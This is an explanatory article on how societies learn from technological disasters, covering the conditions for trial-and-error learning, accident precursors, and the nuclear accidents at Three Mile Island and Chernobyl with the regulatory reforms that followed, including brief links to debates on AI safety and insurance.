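# Learning from technological disasters, and whether trial and error is enough for high-stakes systems

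## What learning by trial and error requires

Learning from technological disasters means studying accidents in hazardous systems, such as nuclear reactors, chemical plants, spacecraft and airliners, and changing the designs, working habits and laws that let them happen. Governments wrote many of these industries' safety rules after serious accidents, and in many cases smaller failures had already revealed part of the problem. Scholars disagree about how far to rely on this way of learning. Some think societies become safer mainly by making and correcting mistakes, while others argue that certain technologies could do harm so large and permanent that nobody would get a second attempt. People now cite the same accidents as evidence in arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence.

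Trial and error means trying something, observing what goes wrong, and correcting it before trying again. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) gives a small example from the early history of pesticides. Soon after inorganic pesticides came into use in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Fruit growers were sceptical at first, but they needed bees to pollinate their trees, so they paid attention. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the blossom was over, and growers quickly followed the advice.

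### Five conditions

The orchard story could have gone wrong at several points, and each of them corresponds to something that trial and error needs.

The error has to be survivable. The growers lost bees and perhaps some fruit, but they kept their orchards and could try again the next season. The people harmed by an error, however, are often not the people who learn from it. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved a pesticide called leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes. The agency withdrew its approval after press coverage of severe nervous disorders among workers at the Texas plant that made it.

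Somebody also has to notice the error soon, because people keep repeating a mistake until they know it is one. If a new spray spreads to 1,000 farms a year and its harm takes ten years to show, 10,000 farms will be using it before anyone has a reason to stop. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2020) presents a general model of this problem. A decision-maker keeps adding to a stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere, and any level not tried before may trigger a catastrophe, which arrives only after a random delay. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of safety, since an earlier step may already have triggered one. Someone who has moved slowly can be more confident than someone who has moved fast, because they have had time to see what most of their steps did.

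Noticing harm is of limited use unless people can trace it to its cause, which was the purpose of the netting around the tree. Morone and Woodhouse describe several cases where, without such a test, people easily blamed the wrong thing. When livestock fell ill on farms that used pesticides, the incidents that anyone investigated seem to have come from carelessness or mislabelled containers, not from normal spraying. In 1925 newspapers wrongly blamed an epidemic around Philadelphia on spray residues in fruit. Federal inspectors did then find apples with very high residues, so a false alarm can be useful, but only if someone investigates it.

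What people learn from one trial must also apply to the next. Lessons from one spring in an orchard can apply to the next because the two are much alike. But houseflies in Sweden became resistant to the insecticide DDT by 1946, only two years after it was introduced there, so experience from the first season was a poor guide to the third. The same problem arises when a new machine is much larger than the last one or works on a different principle.

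Finally, the error has to be correctable at a price people will pay. Waiting for the blossom to fall cost the growers almost nothing. Vinyl chloride, the raw material of a common plastic, turned out to cause cancer, but by the mid-1970s the industry around it accounted for 1 percent of US gross national product, according to a US Senate committee. The committee thought regulation was far harder than it would have been before everyone came to depend on the plastic.

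The five conditions are necessary for trial and error to work, but a society can meet them all and still fail to learn. The US Department of Agriculture spent about a decade trying to teach fruit growers about arsenic residues, with little success. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, Diamond (2003) sorts such failures into four loose groups: people do not anticipate a problem, do not perceive it once it has come, do not try to solve it, or try and do not succeed.

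### Four difficulties with some modern technologies

Morone and Woodhouse were surprised that the United States had had close calls but no catastrophe as risky civilian technologies spread through American life. Social scientists generally regard trial and error as indispensable in complex decisions, and Morone and Woodhouse give four reasons why some technologies seem badly suited to it.

A trial may cover a huge area, even the whole globe, so that an error puts billions of people at risk. Its effects may be partly or wholly irreversible. A polluted aquifer, for example, can take centuries to regenerate. Feedback, the information that something has gone wrong, may take many years to arrive. There may also be too many hazards to watch. American industry was at one time using more than sixty thousand chemicals, and nobody had the information needed to decide which ones deserved attention first.

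When evidence of harm is slow to emerge, exposure can become widespread before anyone knows how harmful a technology is, as happened with DDT. By Morone and Woodhouse's account, persuasive evidence of DDT's harmful effects took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and for lead and asbestos it took longer. Meanwhile, DDT was building up in people's bodies. In the late 1950s the average person carried 5 to 7 parts per million, farm workers carried 17.1, and one worker in an insecticide plant had 648. These figures roughly doubled in the 1960s. At the time, nobody had solid evidence about whether such levels caused serious illness in people.

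Yet trial and error impressed the two political scientists more than they had expected. The long lag slowed learning about pesticides but did not prevent it. Around 1970, residues of DDT and other persistent pesticides in American food were uncomfortably close to the official tolerance limit. The expected daily intake of malathion, one of the less persistent chemicals farmers used later, was under 1 percent of its limit.

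Pesticides are a favourable case for trial and error because about six hundred chemicals are in use and fewer than a third of them predominate, so regulators could conceivably monitor them all. The harm along the way was still substantial, and Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that some of it may be permanent. They also concede that luck might explain part of the good American record, and that some cancers from earlier exposure might not yet have appeared. They conclude that regulators should add to trial and error rather than abandon it, and most of their book is about five strategies for doing so.

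### How much a society can lose and still learn

People arguing about risky technology often use "irreversible" for very different kinds of loss without distinguishing them. A failure is irreversible if those affected cannot restore what they lost. Every fatal accident is irreversible in this sense, yet nearly every industry has had fatal accidents and gone on to improve. A death does not stop investigators from finding the cause or engineers from changing the design. Trial and error can therefore still work after fatal accidents, although this does not make the deaths morally acceptable.

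Contaminated land and water recover slowly, if at all. In 1975 workers at a chemical plant in Hopewell, Virginia, were found to have brain and liver disorders caused by the pesticide kepone, and investigators found that the plant had been discharging dangerous waste into the James River for three years. The authorities closed the river to commercial fishing for several years. Arsenic has lasted longer. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the 1920s some orchard soils held more than forty times the natural concentration, and that in parts of the Mississippi Valley the residue of old spraying was still ruining rice crops when they wrote in the 1980s. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are permanent. Whether other damage counts as reversible depends on the period considered, since a loss that a government sees as temporary may last for the whole working life of a fisherman or farmer.

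An industry can also be lost. In late 1925 and early 1926, after a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported apples, the British government threatened to embargo all American produce. The exporters limited the residues and kept their market. If they had lost it permanently, growers elsewhere could still have learned from their mistake. But when a whole technology disappears after an accident, its skilled people disperse and its operating record stops, so nobody finds out whether a corrected version would have been safe. Abandoning the technology is sometimes justified despite that loss.

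A disaster that ends the whole society differs from the other losses because nobody is left to investigate the failure and try again with more care. The argument from existential risk depends on this case.

### Accidents, near misses and precursors

One way to learn without the harm of an accident is to study events that stop short of one. Here, an accident means an unintended event that does serious harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* defines the term more broadly, to include events whose potential consequences are more than negligible.

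A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did no serious harm. The standard example is two aircraft almost colliding. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression of events, in which one more would have produced the accident. A precursor is an earlier, milder event that contains part of the sequence of a later accident, and it may be a long way from disaster. A backup pump that fails during a routine test is a precursor, since an accident might begin when the main pump fails and continue when the backup fails too. A near miss is a particularly severe precursor, because nearly all of the events in the sequence have happened.

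The case for studying near misses rests on an old assumption in engineering that only chance separates them from accidents. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004) traces this assumption to 1931. If it is right, near misses offer much of the information that accidents do, with far less harm, and there are many more of them. But people can also take a near miss as reassurance, because nothing terrible happened. Organisations can fail to learn for more ordinary reasons too. According to *Flirting with Disaster* in Issues in Science and Technology, staff may not recognise or report a precursor, analysts may not pick it out from other signals, and managers may not complete the correction.

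The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates how likely each event was to lead to core damage, the overheating that breaks or melts reactor fuel. When equipment is found broken but nothing else has happened, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if that probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

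The first results came out in 1982. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) recounts that reviewers went through about 19,400 reports that plants had filed by law and found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. From these they estimated that severe core damage would occur about 2.3 times per thousand reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. The figure is rough because the models were crude and treated very different plants as if they were alike. Still, the method is attractive because it estimates the risk from small events, without waiting for a series of meltdowns.

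### What a reactor has to do

Understanding the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima requires a little reactor physics. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) lists three basic safety functions: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material.

A nuclear reactor gets its power from a chain reaction. An atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and splits, which releases heat and two or three more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Operators control the rate with rods that absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods in slows the reaction, and in an emergency the control system drives them all in within two to four seconds. In American reactors, water carries away the heat and also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The NRC's *The Fission Process and Heat Production* explains that if the water gets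 too hot or forms steam bubbles, it slows fewer neutrons and the power falls. This effect depends on the reactor's design, and the reactor at Chernobyl behaved differently.

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and go on giving off energy, known as decay heat. Immediately after shutdown, decay heat is about 7 percent of the earlier power, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992). It may fall to about 2 percent within an hour and 1 percent within a day, then declines much more slowly. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat therefore still produces about 70 at the moment it shuts down and about 10 a day later. Unless something carries that heat away, the fuel will eventually melt, so the reactor needs cooling, and usually electricity to run the pumps, long after shutdown.

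Several barriers keep the radioactive material in: the fuel pellets and their metal cladding, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment, a sealed structure meant to hold the material if the other barriers fail. Engineers decide how strong to make the plant by setting a design basis, the set of faults and natural events that the plant must withstand. According to the IAEA report, nobody can guarantee that events will stay within the design basis.

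That is one reason for defence in depth, the principle of having several independent barriers so that no single failure causes a disaster. The report describes five levels. Good design and construction keep faults rare. Control systems catch the faults that still occur. If those systems fail, safety equipment such as emergency cooling deals with accidents the plant was designed to withstand. For accidents beyond those, operators have further measures to limit the damage. The last level is an emergency response outside the plant to protect the public. This protection depends on the levels being independent, and the report warns that a fire, flood or earthquake can both cause an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

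Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the likelihood of accidents from the chances of component failures and human errors, and the result can depend heavily on whether those failures are independent. The NRC's *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)* describes the method as assessing what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power with a probability of 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 a year, or once in 100,000 years. But if a flood large enough to cut the outside supply and disable both generators comes once in a thousand years, it is a hundred times more likely than the three failures happening independently. An analyst who left out the flood would badly underestimate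 the risk, even with every other calculation correct. The first assessment of this kind for commercial reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, appeared in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

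## Three Mile Island, 1979

The worst accident in American commercial nuclear power happened on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Part of the core of the plant's second reactor melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut off most of the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made the same mistake without serious consequences. Three people had since warned of the danger in writing, but none of their warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

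### How the reactor lost its cooling water

Three Mile Island had pressurised water reactors, in which high-pressure water circulates through the core and heats water in a second circuit to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, keeps the pressure in the first circuit steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high and should close once it has dropped.

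The trouble probably began in equipment that purifies the water in the second circuit. That circuit stopped taking enough heat from the reactor, so the pressure in the first circuit rose and the relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure fell, the valve stayed open, and cooling water escaped through it while the fuel kept producing decay heat.

Two weeks later, President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It found that the operators had relied on a control room light that seemed to show that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant's owner had installed the light about a year earlier, after the valve had stuck open.

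The operators had other clues. Escaping water heats the pipe beyond the valve, but that pipe had been abnormally hot for weeks, so a high reading there was not unusual. More than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some of the indicators they most needed were on the back of the control panel.

The water level in the pressuriser misled the operators most. They used it to judge how much water the reactor held, which normally works well enough. But as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, because without its cushion of steam they could lose control of the pressure. So they cut the flow from the emergency pumps,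 which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

The leak went on for more than two hours, and much of the core was out of the water for long periods. The fuel rods' hot metal cladding reacted with steam, rupturing on about 90 percent of the rods and producing roughly half a ton of hydrogen. Some of the hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch, but the containment held. About 7.5 million curies of radioactive iodine stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit, while 13 to 17 curies had escaped outside by the end of April. Blandford and May report in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that there were no injuries or adverse health effects. The Kemeny Commission estimated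 that the accident would cost more than $1 billion even if the owner could repair the reactor, which it never did.

Investigators disagreed about how much of this was the operators' fault. The Kemeny Commission held that their actions had turned a minor incident into an accident, though it said deficient training had left them unprepared. A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, did not accept operator error as a major cause. According to Blandford and May, the Rogovin report mainly blamed training, procedures, misleading instruments, control room design and poor diagnosis by the whole management group on site. The two inquiries differed more in emphasis than in facts. On either account, replacing the crew would have changed little if the new crew had the same training and indicator light.

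### The warning from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressure fell, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. The outcome was mild because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so it had far less decay heat to remove, and because after about 20 minutes someone stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve.

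Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, and people in three organisations saw what might happen next time. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the NRC did not tell the utilities. About a month later a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox asked for clearer instructions to operators, and an internal company memorandum warned that at full power the core would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have been uncovered. The company did not tell its customers either. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, independently worked out the problem of a rising water level and falling pressure. His analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's expert advisory committee in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him, and again nobody informed the utilities.

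The valve failure at Davis-Besse was one of several. The Kemeny Commission counted nine earlier occasions on which relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. Blandford and May report eleven earlier failures involving the valve but do not say that it stuck open each time, which may explain the difference. On either count, Babcock & Wilcox had enough cases to see a pattern, but it did not inform its customers of these failures or stress them in its training.

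A notice might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, reports of events at other plants could take months to reach the training department and then go unread for months more, and the department held only one two-hour class a year on experience elsewhere. Trial and error had worked as far as the diagnosis, since engineers had noticed the error while its consequences were still small and traced it to its cause. But nobody was responsible for making sure that operators at other plants heard about it.

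The Reactor Safety Study of the mid-1970s gave a more general warning, that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated and could have the same consequences. American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years by 1979, and the Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected by then. The commission was judging in hindsight, and even if the expected number of such accidents was exactly one, there was about a 37 percent chance of having had none. But the finding that small leaks were more likely than large breaks was useful whatever the exact odds, and the NRC had made no systematic use of the study when it reviewed designs.

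### What the industry and the regulator changed

In the year after the accident the NRC issued an action plan aimed mainly at reducing operator error through better training and redesigned control rooms. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988, and that their training staff grew eightfold in a decade while the number of operating plants grew by 66 percent. To remedy the misleading light, every pressurised water reactor also acquired an acoustic sensor on the pipe beyond the relief valve, according to the NRC. Operators can use it to check that the valve has really closed.

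The NRC also placed more of its own people at the plants. Its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) lists having at least two resident inspectors at each site, who work there daily, among the main changes in the agency's history. Plants must notify the agency immediately of serious events. The agency also expanded emergency planning and began staffing an operations centre around the clock. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* describes how the NRC and the industry both built up systems for sharing operating experience.

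The industry's own system was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 and still pay for. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record. By the end of 1980, every American utility with a nuclear plant running or under construction had joined. INPO sends teams to evaluate plants, accredits training programmes, circulates reports of events and helps with recurring equipment faults.

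INPO cannot revoke a licence, so it relies on other means to make utilities act, including peer pressure. Blandford and May draw on Joseph Rees's study *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the risk that a bad accident at one company's plant could discredit all the utilities. When INPO tells an executive that a plant is badly run, it speaks for the other companies that would suffer for it. INPO also deals separately with workers, managers and senior executives, so news of a problem is more likely to reach the top of the company.

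INPO's ratings also put financial pressure on utilities, because investors use them to value utility shares and insurers use them to set premiums. Insurance can otherwise make a company less careful, because it covers part of the company's losses. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can outweigh that effect if they monitor their customers and charge each one according to its risk. Trout's main case is the companies developing advanced AI, which would also share the damage to their reputation from what Trout calls an "AI Three Mile Island". Nuclear accidents are rare, so INPO's ratings give insurers something else to base premiums on. WANO, the worldwide body modelled on INPO after Chernobyl, has no comparable way to apply financial pressure.

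### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

Meltdowns are too rare to show whether any of this worked, so David and colleagues studied unplanned outages, which are much more common. More than 70 percent of these began with a scram, or rapid emergency shutdown. A scram at high power strains the equipment, and one more failure at that moment can turn a malfunction into something worse. Nearly 80 percent of the unplanned outages in their data began with an equipment failure or an operator's mistake.

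The study covers 47 American plants that entered service before 1976. It divides their history from 1976 to 1991 into 5,349 periods of operation, each lasting from a start-up to the next shutdown. Its statistical model estimates a running reactor's risk of an unplanned outage at each moment, adjusting for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous shutdown and the early problems of new plants. The study could then compare each plant's risk before the accident, during the reforms and after them.

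Compared with 1976–79, average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 and 49 percent lower in 1986–91 (95 percent confidence interval: 44 to 54 percent). Over the whole period, risk fell by a statistically significant amount at 27 plants and rose significantly at none. The gains were concentrated in the plants that had started out worst. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

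The reforms applied to every plant, so there was no comparison group to show whether they caused the improvement. David and colleagues make a reasonable but circumstantial case that they did, based on the pattern of improvement. Plants' improvement usually slows after about ten years, but these plants improved faster in their second decade, when the large training and redesign programmes had had time to take effect. The worst plants were also the ones that the NRC and INPO had most reason to press. A sceptic could say that those plants had simply been unlucky and were bound to drift back towards the average. David and colleagues reply that the best plants should then have got worse, and they did not.

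The study acknowledges a more serious weakness in the measure. Before the accident, the other reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk in the sample, even though it had the same valve flaw as the reactor that had the accident. A plant can run smoothly for years with a dangerous fault as long as the faulty part isn't needed.

Later figures support the same conclusion. The NRC reports that by 2022 the average American reactor activated its safety systems less than once a year outside tests, and that the number of significant events had been close to zero for more than 25 years. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* adds that 90 of the 95 reactors under the NRC's oversight were in its top performance category for 2025. Because the NRC assigns those ratings itself, they are the least useful of these figures for identifying problems it might be missing.

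### Estimating the risk from precursors

The NRC's precursor programme, which began in 1979, is meant to catch faults that don't show up in outage figures. A panel reviewing the Reactor Safety Study had recommended it before the Three Mile Island accident. When one of the South Texas reactors lost its outside electricity in July 2024, its generators and backup pumps started as they should, and analysts put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls this chance the conditional core damage probability.

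Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rate of core damage. Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, and have 20 precursors. Eighteen each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in core damage, and the other two each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total is 0.00018 + 0.002, or 0.00218 expected cases of core damage. Dividing by 1,000 reactor-years gives a rate of about one case per 460,000 reactor-years.

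Nearly all of that total comes from two events, whose probabilities come from a model of what would have happened next. If the analysts underestimated those two probabilities by a factor of ten, the true figure is about one in 50,000. Davis-Besse in 1977 shows how such an error could arise. A model that assumed emergency injection would continue once the pumps had started would have rated the event as mild, because it would have left out the possibility that operators would turn the pumps down. The National Academies sensibly conclude that a risk assessment can give valuable information about a plant's weak points even where nobody can calculate the absolute risk.

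The real data are similarly lopsided. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. Hunter found no significant trend in the overall number during the decade and takes this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. This is weak evidence, because a moderate change in either direction would be hard to detect with about seven precursors a year. Failures of backup diesel generators have become more common, with 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the record set in 1990–92.

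The number of precursors also depends on the NRC's threshold. For events that force a shutdown, the threshold varies between plants and can be higher than one in a million. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to an automatic shutdown, and analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. That was higher than for the South Texas event, but the fire did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million.

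### Davis-Besse again, 2002

The hardest test of the 1979 reforms came at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the first warning. When it shut down for refuelling in February 2002, workers found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. In places all six inches of steel had gone, and only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick was holding in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the damage was close enough to the control rods to raise doubts about whether the reactor could be shut down. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the corrosion as the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

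There had been signs of corrosion, and Blandford and May think the company probably did not act on them because it put production first. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the NRC. But the NRC had suspected enough to intervene. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a report by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, recounts that NRC staff prepared an order to close the plant by the end of 2001, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. Blandford and May consider the episode a failure by INPO as well as by the company and the NRC.

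The failure also resembled the one in 1977. Plants in other countries had already had trouble with similar parts, where tubes pass through the vessel lid. Many people at the NRC and in the American industry did not know about this trouble, and some who did wrongly decided that it did not apply to American reactors. After more than twenty years of work on sharing experience, a relevant warning had again failed to reach the people who needed it.

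This time, though, someone found the fault before it caused an accident. The NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency accepted all but two. A year later, better methods of visual inspection developed after Davis-Besse helped inspectors at South Texas find small deposits of boron, a sign of leaking reactor water, under one of the reactor vessels. The industry and the NRC could still learn quickly from a near miss. But even with INPO and the resident inspectors in place, they had not made a company report a fault it preferred to ignore.

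### Can extra safety equipment make a plant more dangerous?

Some critics thought the reforms were themselves doing harm. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argued in 1987 that regulators kept adding safety devices one at a time without asking how each would affect the rest of the plant. Their best example is the snubber, a device that anchors pipes to keep an earthquake from shaking them apart. "Four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers," an NRC inspector told them. Snubbers can fail, they get in the way of inspections, and workers may misalign them when putting them back after a check. They also stiffen the pipes, which puts them under more stress as they heat and cool with every start-up and shutdown, and those happen far more often than earthquakes.

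The hydrogen burn at Three Mile Island led to a similar problem. Filling a containment with nitrogen prevents hydrogen from burning, but people who go inside then need breathing apparatus in hot, cramped conditions, so they will inspect the equipment less often. The Tennessee Valley Authority instead chose igniters for its new Sequoyah plant, which burn off the hydrogen before much can collect. Inspectors' time is also limited. After 1979 the NRC moved staff from routine inspections to work arising from the accident, and it told Congress that it had completed only about 30 percent of required inspections. Nichols and Wildavsky suggest that the missed inspections may have contributed to a leak at Indian Point, in New York, in 1982.

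The light at Three Mile Island fits Nichols and Wildavsky's argument that a safety measure can do harm. The owner added it because the valve had stuck, and it helped to persuade the operators that the valve had not stuck again. But this does not show that the measures after 1979 did harm on balance. Nichols and Wildavsky themselves say that nobody knew how safe the plants were. Unplanned outages fell as the requirements accumulated, which suggests that the ordinary running of the plants improved. Many of the changes were also to training and communication, which add no pipes or valves.

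Testing is a harder case. Nichols and Wildavsky point out that test starts wear out diesel generators, and that the NRC once decided against extra tests at a Florida plant for this reason. But in October 2024 a generator at Waterford failed during a 24-hour test, and without the test the fault might have stayed hidden until the plant needed the generator. How often to test depends on how much wear each test causes and how many faults it finds, and plants can measure both. Nichols and Wildavsky accepted regulation but wanted fewer detailed specifications and more general standards for how the whole plant should perform.

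### The rewriting of the rules in 2025 and 2026

That idea now has considerable official support. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to reform its rules and license reactors faster. By late 2026 the agency had completed only part of the work. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page licensing proposal at the start of July. In September the NRC was proposing changes to both licensing and oversight for existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC argues that the changes would remove outdated requirements, allow more flexibility and match the rules more closely to the actual risks.

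The first major change to the reactor rules to become final under the order came in October, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) carries the agency's announcement. Companies applying for a commercial licence may now use test results and analyses from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. In the rule's text, the NRC describes this as an additional way to demonstrate a design's safety functions. Its value depends on how far the lessons from one reactor apply to another, so applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The NRC says it will still make its own assessment.

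In November the NRC announced a narrower role for its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts established by law. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and the most important safety issues. The NRC says this will help it meet the order's "aggressive" timetable and keep independent review where it is most useful. The committee's chairman supports the change.

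The case against concerns regulators' independence and how anyone decides which issues matter. Blandford and May, writing years before the order, argued that regulators should be insulated from political pressure as far as possible, and a presidential timetable for licensing is political pressure. In 2001 the NRC gave way to much less pressure, when one company wanted to keep one reactor running for about six more weeks. A review limited to the important issues also has to identify them correctly. Before 1979 the relief valve at Three Mile Island was not classed as "safety-related", and the owner's quality checks did not cover it.

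Supporters can answer that regulators can now rank equipment by risk far better than they could in 1979, and that a wide remit doesn't guarantee that a body will pay attention to a warning. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was one of the bodies that received the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer's analysis in 1978, and its remit at the time allowed it to raise the alarm.

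## Chernobyl, 1986

The worst nuclear power accident in history happened on 26 April 1986 at the Chernobyl plant, about eighty miles north of Kiev in Soviet Ukraine. During a safety test, power in the plant's fourth reactor surged out of control, and an explosion destroyed the reactor and spread radioactive material across Europe. As at Three Mile Island, earlier events had exposed the danger. Soviet engineers had found a flaw in the control rods more than two years before and had written to the plant's director about it.

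### Two dangerous properties

Chernobyl's four reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite blocks slow the neutrons and water flows past the fuel in separate tubes to carry off the heat. Boiling reduces the power of an American reactor but raises the power of an RBMK, because the water absorbs some neutrons and the graphite slows them with or without water. When the water turns to steam, more neutrons are left to split atoms, and the added heat boils more water.

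How boiling affected the power depended on the state of the core. With fresh fuel and fixed absorbers in some of the tubes, boiling slightly reduced the power. The designers allowed operators to remove the absorbers as the fuel aged to get more energy from each load, and boiling then increased the power.

Engineers measure such effects in units of β (beta), the small share of neutrons that decaying fragments emit late, rather than at the moment of splitting. A reactor is controllable because its chain reaction has to wait for these late neutrons. If a disturbance adds more than 1β, the reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply within a second. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) recounts that the designers had calculated that losing the cooling water would add about 2β at most, after which the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards put the effect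 of losing all the water at about 5β, with no automatic recovery.

The control rods could also add power when they were supposed to cut it. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing section of each rod and kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power in the lower part of the core rose at first. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

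An emergency shutdown worked promptly when many control rods were partly inserted, because those rods began to cut the power as soon as they moved. After the accident, analysts calculated how a shutdown would have gone with different margins, meaning the equivalent number of rods still in the core. With a margin of about 30, the shutdown was strong from the start. With 15, it had little effect in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped up the chain reaction for the first eight seconds. The operating rules required an immediate shutdown if the margin fell to 15, but the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

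### The test

The test concerned a safety feature. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need between 40 seconds and three minutes to restart the cooling pumps, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*. The designers wanted the still-spinning turbine to power the pumps in the meantime. The fourth reactor had gone into service in December 1983 before anyone had shown that this worked, and three earlier attempts at the plant had failed. In the previous year's attempt, the turbine's power had run down too quickly, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

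Operators began lowering the power early on 25 April. That afternoon the controller of the Kiev grid asked them to wait, so the reactor ran at about half power until 23:10, and the night shift had to carry out the test. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. At 00:28, as the operators switched from one control system to another, the power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1 percent of normal. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists blames an operator who forgot to enter a setting. The IAEA's experts had also blamed an operator in 1986, but by 1992 they had reports that the control system had not worked properly.

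The operators raised more control rods to recover the power. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 megawatts, well short of the 700 in the test plan, but they went ahead with the test. All eight main pumps were running, the water entering the core was close to boiling, and almost all the rods were at the top. A calculation from the recorded data later put the margin at 8 rods, but nobody in the control room knew that.

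At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed down, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent. The instruments showed nothing that called for action. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button; a Soviet commission of inquiry could not establish why. Three seconds later alarms showed that the power was too high and rising too fast. Fuel broke up and burst the tubes around it. The enclosure around the core could withstand two burst tubes at once, but more than two burst, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, tearing the other tubes and jamming the control rods about halfway down.

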